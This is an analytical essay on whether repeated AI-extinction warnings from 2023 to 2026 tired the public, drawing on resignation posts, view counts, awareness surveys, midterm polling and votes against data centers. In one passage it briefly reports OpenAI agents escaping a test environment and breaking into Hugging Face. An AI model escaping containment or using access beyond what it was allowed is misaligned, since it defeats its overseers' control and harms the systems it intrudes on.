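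These answers explain why Italy might have had fewer problems than forecasters expected, but not why it had hardly any visible ones. Embarrassed officials can hide a faulty payroll program, but not a national blackout. So the forecasts of widespread breakdown in unprepared countries were wrong, and much of the spending by smaller organizations was probably unnecessary. Big American banks may still have needed their repairs, because they ran enormous, closely linked systems, and it would have been hard to fix many failures at once while customers waited for their money. Comparing American banks that made repairs with similar ones that didn't would be much more informative than comparing the United States with Russia, but no big bank was willing to go without repairs.

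### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A tornado warning has no effect on whether a tornado touches down, so forecasters can score it by looking at what happened. Y2K warnings, however, were meant to change what happened. Suppose an engineer finds a real fault in a company's payroll program and repairs it in 1998. In January 2000 everybody gets paid, just as they would have if the program had never had a fault, so the staff can't tell the difference. The tornado forecasters' method would count the engineer's warning as a false alarm whether or not the fault was real.

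This problem, sometimes called the preparedness paradox, can make people distrust those whose warnings did the most good. It also gives bad forecasters an excuse. Investment Executive's *The Y2K bug* argued that the doomsayers could claim victory whatever happened, because computer failures would have proved them right and the absence of failures could be credited to their warnings. An uneventful New Year's Day is consistent with both effective warnings and exaggerated ones, so it is poor evidence for either.

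To get better evidence than the outcome provides, an engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of the payroll program and record what broke. Investigators could collect thousands of such tests and estimate what the repairs had prevented. Slate complained that the Senate committee avoided inquiring deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that people who had been worried about Y2K mostly wanted to forget it. That left the public to judge the repairs by the absence of visible failures.

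### Warnings of an event that can happen only once

Someone in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year and can learn from experience how much attention they deserve. Nobody can learn this way about warnings of nuclear war between superpowers or loss of control over advanced AI, because neither has happened, and human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Until such an event happens, the false-alarm ratio for warnings about it is 100 percent, however good the warnings are.

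A long quiet period is weaker evidence that a risk is low than it seems. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 percent a year, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and fifty years pass without one. The chance of that happening was 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, if the first expert was right, and about 95 percent if the second was. This record supports the second estimate over the first, but only by a factor of about 1.6. Anyone who treated the first expert's annual warnings as fifty false alarms would be far too confident that the danger wasn't real.

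More definite warnings can fail. An expert might say there is a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, and the five years might pass quietly without anyone doing much to prevent it. If the expert was right, that outcome had only a 10 percent chance. Whether past warnings about AI were false alarms, as some critics say, therefore depends on the probabilities and deadlines they included. Most listeners won't remember those details, and they may hold one person's failed prediction against someone more careful.

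Giving probabilities could protect such warnings from the false-alarm effect, as it did in the road-salting game, but it can also make people less cautious when the probability is low. In one version of the game, salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above about 17 percent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, players who saw the probability salted less than players who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a one-in-five chance was too small to bother with. When LeClerc gave players a recommendation along with the probability, they took no more unwise risks than players who saw only the temperature. A 1 percent chance of a global catastrophe would be even easier to dismiss, so people who warn of one probably need to recommend a response as well as give the probability.

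## Warnings of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

Since early 2023, researchers and executives have repeatedly warned the public that AI could wipe out humanity. People have had to judge each warning by who gave it, what else was in the news and whether they had heard it before. If repetition alone tires people, each new warning should have reached fewer of them than the last.

### From the open letters to the lull

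The first big public warning of this period was an open letter of March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called for an immediate pause in building more powerful AI systems. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OODA Loop, a technology news site, remarked on how quickly the conversation had moved in six months from chatbots that wrote "funny sea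 shanties" to human extinction.

Several later warnings came from current and departing employees of AI companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

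On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The table's view counts for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the count for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026).

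| Date | Warning | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter | More than 30,000 signatures |
| May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google | No comparable count |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Hundreds of signatures |
| May 2024 | Leike's resignation post | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Sharma's resignation post | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
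| July 2026 | AI company employees' letter | More than 1,100 signatures |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation thread | 169 million views in five days |

Between Sharma's resignation and the July letter, some commentators thought the subject was being discussed much less. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published that March, described the alarm of 2023 and concluded that "we moved on". People had started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. In May, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026) that the heads of AI companies were backing away from apocalyptic talk because they were preparing to sell shares, the public had come to view AI less favorably and journalists had become more skeptical.

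Neither account depends on fatigue. People who use a chatbot every day without harm may decide that it isn't very dangerous, and people who hear fewer warnings from executives are reminded of the danger less often. Both happened with nuclear weapons after 1963. The lull is also only an impression, since nobody who described it counted articles or conversations. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described it while introducing an interview with Nate Soares, who had just spent months promoting a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

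### What the view counts can and can't show

Simple fatigue can't explain the view counts of the resignation posts. In March 2026 the counts seemed to support it, because Sharma's post had drawn about a sixth as many views as Leike's, although the figure for Sharma covers only two days. But Coxon's thread, posted only seven months after Sharma's and two months after the employees' letter, got about 28 times as many views as Leike's post.

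Habituation is harder to rule out, because people who have tuned out a familiar warning may respond again when it changes. Coxon's message was much blunter than Sharma's and included a date. The earlier extinction warnings were also familiar mainly to people who followed AI. Doyle, a commentator, thought the biggest surprise of the episode was how few people had known of them. People can't be tired of a warning they are hearing for the first time, so the response of a large new audience could have hidden some weariness among people who had heard earlier warnings.

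Some people whose job is to follow the subject showed signs of weariness. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, began an article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". The columnist Billy MacInnes also sounded weary in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Both still wrote about the subject, so their weariness didn't reduce the coverage.

X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, so the same person can add several. If the average viewer saw Coxon's thread four times, 169 million views came from about 42 million people. Lichtenberg at one point treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which would be right only if nobody had seen the thread twice. Changes in how X recommends posts could also have made a count in 2026 larger than one in 2024, but they seem unlikely to have made it 28 times larger, since Sharma's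 count was also from 2026.

Signatures can't be compared with views, because the number of signatures on the employees' letter depended on how many employees were willing to sign it, not on how many people read about it.

A bigger problem is that the series includes only warnings that somebody remembered. Suppose ten people a year warn publicly about AI, and each warning has a 2 percent chance of going viral. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If fatigue halves each warning's chance to 1 percent but the number of people giving warnings grows to 40, the chance of at least one viral warning rises to 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. So a post can break records even if the public is somewhat fatigued. To measure fatigue, a researcher would have to collect all the resignation posts and open letters, including the ones nobody noticed, and check whether the typical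 one was reaching fewer people.

### Awareness of AI as an extinction risk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, has measured something closer to salience, namely whether people think of AI without being prompted. Since December 2022 it has asked American adults to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI in the question. It counts people as aware if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". It recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

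| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026, before Coxon's post | 34% |

With 300 people, the margin of error is roughly four or five points either way at these levels. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could therefore be chance, but the one from 24 to 34 percent probably isn't. Awareness rose fastest just after ChatGPT's launch and in the first eight months or so of 2026, by a little over one point a month in both periods. In between it rose by less than half a point a month, but it never fell. The Observatory suspects the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and the summer's news about AI systems going out of control.

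The level of awareness is less trustworthy than the trend. Otto acknowledged in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the report on the December 2025 survey, that some participants hadn't taken the questions seriously and that the percentage meant little by itself. People who take online surveys for money may also hear more about AI than most Americans do. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 people in Britain a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Only 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25 percent for asteroids and other cosmic events.

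When the pollster YouGov had given Britons a list of possible causes the year before, about 17 percent chose AI. To explain the difference, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. If the second explanation is right, part of the rise in the American series could come from people becoming less embarrassed to name AI. Because respondents can give only three answers, some may also start naming AI when memories of COVID-19 fade and they stop listing pandemics, even if they fear AI no more than before.

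Even with these doubts, the series suggests that the public had not tired of hearing about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also shows no general decline in worry. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among American liberals and barely changed among conservatives.

### Why Coxon's post spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made Coxon's argument in a 2014 book, and more prominent people than Coxon had repeated it since, as Philip Ball points out in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Most explanations for the reaction therefore concern the circumstances rather than the argument.

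One difference from 2023 is that Americans had turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Lichtenberg reports that three polling organizations independently dated the turn to February and March 2026, when opinion went from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and other polls found at least 71 percent opposed to a data center in their area. When Hinton gave his warning on leaving Google in 2023, he had no such public anger to draw on.

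Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that before Coxon's post, the backlash had mostly been about tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. Anger about an electricity bill gives someone no obvious reason to fear extinction, but distrust may link the two. People who already thought AI companies were careless with their town's water and power may have found it easier to believe an employee who called the companies reckless.

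The events of the summer gave people a more direct reason to worry. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026) says people outside the industry had begun to pay attention partly because of this and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. Awareness rose before September, which fits this account.

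Neither explanation easily accounts for the employees' letter. It came out in July, after the break-in and months after opinion on data centers had turned. More than a thousand people signed it, and they were more senior than Coxon. Yet by Lichtenberg's account, the political reaction did not match the one in September, when Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing legislation to pause AI development. So a receptive public wasn't enough to produce that reaction. The letter asked for tools to control the pace of development, which is much less frightening than a claim that everybody could be dead by 2030.

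Support from Coxon's colleagues helped too. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that this made the warning far more explosive. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The heads of AI companies had already signed the statement of 2023, but it was more unusual for current employees to confirm a departing colleague's accusations against their company and to estimate the probability of extinction. Axios adds that researchers often use a figure like 10 percent to express great uncertainty, while most people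 hear it as they would an engineer's estimate of the chance that an airplane will crash.

Coxon had also prepared publicity for the post. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive ready, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a widely read forecast called "AI 2027", appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accuses an organized network of activists of orchestrating the episode, though he accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. Lambert thinks there was some coordination, as is normal for such announcements, and that nobody involved expected the result. Campaigners had organized publicity for the 2023 letters and Soares's book as well, so publicity can explain why the post got a good start, but hardly why it did so much better than they did.

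### Availability cascades

Luck may be part of the answer. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for a self-reinforcing process in which people find a belief more plausible because they hear it more often, and then repeat it to others. The name comes from the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Sensible people can produce the same result through a related process, the *information cascade*. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is credible. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and each hears what the people before them decided. If the first two both say the warning is credible, a third person who privately doubts it has two hunches against one, and sensibly goes along. So does everyone after that. A million people may end up agreeing, but their agreement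 reflects only the first two hunches. If the warning is false, those two will both be wrong one time in nine.

Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of the reaction to Coxon is therefore not evidence that he was wrong, or that he was more likely to be right than Sharma or Hinton.

Cascades would explain why some posts spread much further than nearly identical ones, since a few early shares by popular accounts may make the difference. But almost any sudden success can be explained this way afterwards. The explanation would be more convincing if someone traced how the post spread and found that most people who shared it had already seen many others do so. Opinions that rest on a cascade should also be fragile, because people who relied on others' judgment have little reason of their own to keep them.

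These causes can't be separated with any confidence because there has been only one such episode. The summer's events and the mood about AI probably made a strong reaction possible, and Hubinger's number probably made it larger. It may have been chance that the reaction was to Coxon rather than to another frightened employee a month earlier or later.

### Did the attention last?

New views of the thread fell off quickly. It had more than 110 million views on 9 September, more than 150 million the next afternoon and 169 million on the 13th. By then it was gaining around 6 million a day, a small fraction of its first-day pace but about as many as Leike's post had received altogether. Viral posts slow down like this, and the thread's readers could by then follow the story on television. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) described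 massive coverage within a week of the post.

The press and politicians were still paying attention to the subject a month later. President Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. In an essay for TIME in early October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone at 50 percent. Magazines were still publishing long articles about Coxon at that time. The coverage shows that editors thought readers were interested, but not how many were.

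Search data from the autumn is weak evidence of public concern about extinction. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence", and Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported in October that American searches for that phrase had tripled while interest in "AI" was declining. Coxon had also used the word "superintelligence" for what he feared. Someone who searched for it that month might have been worried about extinction or just trying to understand what Trump meant.

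Searches for more specific phrases can also mislead. Searches for both "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back to their earlier trend the next day, according to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on the forum LessWrong. One person suggested that a European Commission consultation was responsible, but its dates didn't fit well. Public worry rarely starts and stops so abruptly, so the cause may have been automated. A similar jump in autumn 2026 would look like lasting concern to anyone who didn't know about the earlier one.

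### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies benefit from frightening people. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with American tobacco companies, which in the 1950s responded to evidence against smoking by spreading doubt and calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing.

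In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) makes a milder version of the charge. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks that warnings about them sell the product whether or not anyone intends it, because a technology powerful enough to end civilization also seems capable of routine office work. Coxon's post came weeks before Anthropic's planned public stock offering, and many people read Hubinger's support for it as either a blunder or calculated publicity.

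The charge is weak against Coxon himself. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested, so he would not profit if the company's value rose. Hinton also gave up a job to speak. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy, but he defends Coxon against false claims about his career. He also values the thread for showing what people inside the companies think.

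Companies could still gain from a sincere employee's fears, but the critics disagree about how this incentive affects what executives say. Newport argued in May that upcoming share sales were making executives talk less about catastrophe, while in September people cited the same sales as the reason for talking more. Bostrom's book, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, also complicates Ball's claim that the industry imposed the idea of extinction on everyone else.

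A motive to exaggerate can lead people to discount a warning even if it is true, and AI companies have given them some reason to do so. Axios observes that people will suspect hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. The company may know more than the public does, since its staff see new models weeks before release, but people outside the company can't see those models to judge the warning for themselves.

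### Have the warnings been false alarms?

The other common criticism is that people in the AI industry have a poor record of forecasting. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in AI makes them less reliable commentators. Serazio opens his article by describing rogue AI and people calling for a moratorium. The description seems to be about September 2026, but he then reveals that it is about March 2023.

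An older example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

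GPT-2 is a better candidate for a false alarm than the Year 2000 bug. Nobody repaired the model before its release, so the public could see what happened when people used it. The nine-month delay may have given others time to prepare, but it seems unlikely to have made the difference. Still, OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment, and it had warned about convincing fake text, not extinction. Machine-made fakes did become a common complaint, but only after models improved on GPT-2.

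The warnings about extinction are mostly too vague or too recent to have failed. The 2023 letter included a warning of "profound risks" but no date for disaster. Doyle reports that Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years. If the true figure were 20 percent, spread evenly over the period, the chance of surviving the first three years would be 0.8^(3/30), or about 98 percent, so three years without extinction are almost no evidence about whether he was right. Hubinger's estimate will be nearly as hard to refute, because even if the risk of extinction over the decade is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't happen.

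More confident forecasts are at greater risk of being discredited. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes both "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. If that is what they claim, reaching 2035 without either outcome would count heavily against them. However, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the claim conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so the book could fairly be defended on the grounds that nobody had.

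Ball's criticism is also too sweeping about the industry's record. Lambert, who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, says that researchers at the leading companies have repeatedly forecast AI's capabilities correctly, and better than he did. He doubts their next forecast, that AI will improve itself until nobody can control it, because he expects human decisions and the models' remaining weaknesses to slow this down. Their record on capabilities is some reason to listen to them about what AI will do next, but much less reason to trust them about whether it will kill anyone.

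The reach of Coxon's warning suggests that earlier warnings had not reduced public trust, at least not enough to matter. But people can share a post to mock it, and much of his audience had never heard the earlier warnings. A false-alarm effect would appear first among people who remember the 2023 letters and think their warnings proved false. A survey could ask people whether they remember those letters, then compare belief in the latest warning between those who do and those who don't.

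## Worry about AI and its place among voters' priorities

By the fall of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but hardly any named it the country's most important problem. This low ranking is easy to mistake for fatigue. It also matters because politicians have little reason to act on a worry that doesn't affect how people vote.

### How many Americans were worried

At the end of September, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Politico poll from earlier that month similarly found that 63 percent of Americans (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026) saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI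 could destroy humanity*, 2026).

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In November, Our World in Data, a research website, compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, so the general result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

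The amount of worry that surveys find depends on their wording. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", since the outcome would be so bad. People also seem to call a disaster likely when they only mean that they can't rule it out. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 44 percent of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion and 70 percent said it of nuclear weapons.

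Most people also worry more about humans misusing AI than about a rogue AI causing extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

### AI's rank in the midterm elections

Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent named the advancement of computers or technology in September 2026, while 31 percent named an economic problem, 30 percent the government or poor leadership, and 10 percent immigration. That survey began a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation post set off a month of headlines about extinction. In October, the share naming technology was still 1 percent.

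Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may count some worries about AI elsewhere. A truck driver who expects a machine to take his job might say "jobs". But only 1 percent of people mentioned unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2 percent. Some of the 13 percent who named the cost of living may have been thinking of the effect of data centers on electricity bills, though probably few were.

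Other pollsters asked specifically about the congressional elections on 3 November. In July the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy led with 29 percent, followed by government ethics and reform with 9 percent, and fewer than 4 percent named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In October 84 percent of voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). At the end of that month Gallup listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top priorities in its polling (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

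The Associated Press's election poll had similar results. About 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration, the war and AI.

Congressional staff had not expected AI to matter much to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, and 93 percent included inflation, while 6 percent included AI or data centers. But staffers can misjudge the public. Only 5 percent picked voting rights or democracy, which about 3 in 10 voters went on to rank first. The staffers' answers are better evidence of what Congress was likely to spend time on than of what voters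 cared about.

### How the question changes the rank

A poll by the magazine The Argument, which asked voters for their two top issues, put AI a little higher. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 6 percent of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their two. The table compares this with the other formats.

| Pollster | What people had to do | Result for AI |
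|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Name the country's most important problem in their own words | 1% named technology |
| The Argument | Give their two top issues | 6% included AI |
| Quinnipiac | Rate their concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Rate how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

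An open question captures only what comes to mind. Gallup accepts more than one answer, though, and the September percentages add up to 133, so people had some opportunity to mention AI after prices or the president, but almost none did.

A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, but only those the pollster included. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely voters eight issues in February 2026, from the economy to climate change, but AI was not among them and so could not have ranked. Rating questions don't make people choose between issues.

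Polling on climate change shows how much the type of question matters. In September 2025, 44 percent of people ticked climate and the environment when they could select every issue they considered when voting, according to Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*. A year later, 1 percent named the environment in answer to Gallup's open question. Concern about the climate is very unlikely to have fallen that far in a year, so the gap between 73 percent and 1 percent for AI is also mostly what one should expect from two such different questions.

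Gallup's wording is also particularly unfavorable to distant dangers because the question is about a problem facing "this country today". Someone who firmly expects AI to cause a global catastrophe in ten years could still honestly answer that today's problem is the price of groceries.

### Has worry about AI fallen?

A low rank at one moment can't establish fatigue, and data on trends over time are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys about AI provide only a snapshot.

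One of the few questions asked repeatedly is YouGov's on how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, just after the first open letter, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) reported 43 percent that November, and YouGov (2025) reported 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. The June survey had about 1,100 respondents, so the six-point rise was barely larger than sampling error could produce, but the nine-point fall from April 2023 to March 2025 was probably real. By September 2026, concern was well above its 2023 level among liberals and about the same as in 2023 among conservatives. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the public was more worried than in April 2023.

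Responses to a broader question show a similar fall and rise. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The biggest change was among people aged 18 to 29, from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Young adults have taken up AI readily, so if familiarity reduced concern, they should have been among the first to become less worried.

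Warnings were less prominent during part of the dip, and many people were finding chatbots useful, so they had reasons other than fatigue to worry less. The first two years alone might suggest fatigue, but worry then recovered, which makes lasting exhaustion unlikely without ruling out habituation.

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not directly comparable with YouGov's series. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", and it asked during an unusual burst of publicity. The polls therefore don't show a 30-point rise in a year.

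Fatigue can hardly explain AI's low salience. Together with an earlier table from Gallup (2026), the monthly figures go back to November 2025, and the share naming technology never rose above 1 percent in that time. Unlike war, which lost its place on the public's list in the 1960s, AI had no place to lose. Gallup's measure is too coarse to detect small changes at this level, because 1 percent of a typical sample of 1,000 is ten people.

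Worry about AI has changed differently in the two parties, which is another reason to doubt that repeated warnings are wearing the public out. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell by 9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Democrats rose, leaving both at about half. By late September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

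Republicans and Democrats had heard much the same warnings, but the president who took office in 2025 was a Republican and opposed slowing AI down. People probably took some of their views from their party, as with climate change after 2008. Even so, 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, so many of them disagreed with the president on this.

### Competition from prices and the war

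Voters had many other worries. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes growing negativity about the economy and the conflict with Iran. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), 66 percent of likely voters said in late October that gas prices were going up where they lived. If these problems were drawing attention away from AI, more people should have named AI when the problems eased.

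Gallup's monthly figures allow a rough test of whether concern about technology rises when other worries ease. From June to July 2026, the share of people naming an economic problem fell from 36 to 28 percent. The share naming war in the Middle East had already dropped from 8 percent in April to 4 in June, and fell to 3 in July. Immigration rose from 9 to 12 percent between June and July, while technology stayed below half a percent, as it had been in the months before the war began.

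So the war did not keep AI off the list, and AI stayed off it even when economic complaints temporarily dropped. Competition still explains why AI wasn't near the top, because a few problems always take most of the answers to an open-ended question and AI would have to displace one of them. But AI also ranked behind education, healthcare and race relations, which were not dominating the news that fall, so one unusually crowded year cannot fully explain its low rank.

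### Was the worry shallow?

The title of Jain's article suggests that voters who expect extinction "don't care". The article reports that in late May and early June 2026, 27 percent of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent of all voters said so without putting AI among their top two issues. This evidence is stronger than a comparison between two polls because the same people answered both questions.

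Although Jain doesn't do so, these figures can also be used to compare voters who expected extinction with other voters. If 27 percent of voters expected extinction and 25 percent expected it but didn't prioritize AI, then about 2 percent expected it and did prioritize AI. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The remaining 4 percent who prioritized AI came from the other 73 percent of voters, or about 5 percent of that group. Rounding makes both results approximate, but voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

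One explanation, offered by Jain and a colleague, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have had the most exposure to AI. They think opinion could change quickly once the harm became real, though the colleague worried that this would take a crisis.

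People can also believe in a danger but see nothing they can do about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the robots in the *Terminator* films, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Susan Fiske attributed most Americans' inaction on nuclear war in the 1980s to powerlessness, and her explanation fits Theusch too.

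Elections gave people like Theusch little basis for voting on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while no more than 33 percent chose neither on any of the other eleven policy areas. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. A voter who is frightened of AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it has good reason to vote based on healthcare instead.

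It is therefore only partly right to call the worry about AI shallow. People usually mention it only when a pollster asks, and some may not think about it beyond answering the question. But a low priority in a congressional election doesn't prove that people don't care, particularly when neither party has offered them much to vote for on the issue. Only one in ten likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* had been to any candidate's rally or event that year, so most people were not doing much even about the issues they ranked first.

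### The votes against data centers

Some voters had a direct say on AI's infrastructure. On the day of the midterms, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly every case. According to the news site Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents' main complaints were about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

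These votes are not a random sample of American opinion, because a measure usually reaches the ballot through local organizing, which is most likely where a project is already unpopular. But opposition was common nationally too. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 52 percent of likely voters thought building new data centers was bad for the country and 26 percent thought it was good. People in dozens of towns had evidently organized campaigns against a wealthy industry, which takes much more effort than marking one more box on a ballot.

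Compared with the congressional races, the local measures removed most of the obstacles to acting on a worry about AI. Voters didn't have to remember the issue, because it was printed on the ballot. They didn't need to trust either party, and a few hundred votes could decide the result. This supports the view that a lack of opportunity, more than fatigue, had kept people from doing anything about AI. But a vote against a data center may have little to do with AI, since someone might object just as strongly to an aluminum smelter that used as much power.

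### Do nearby harms lead people to the distant one?

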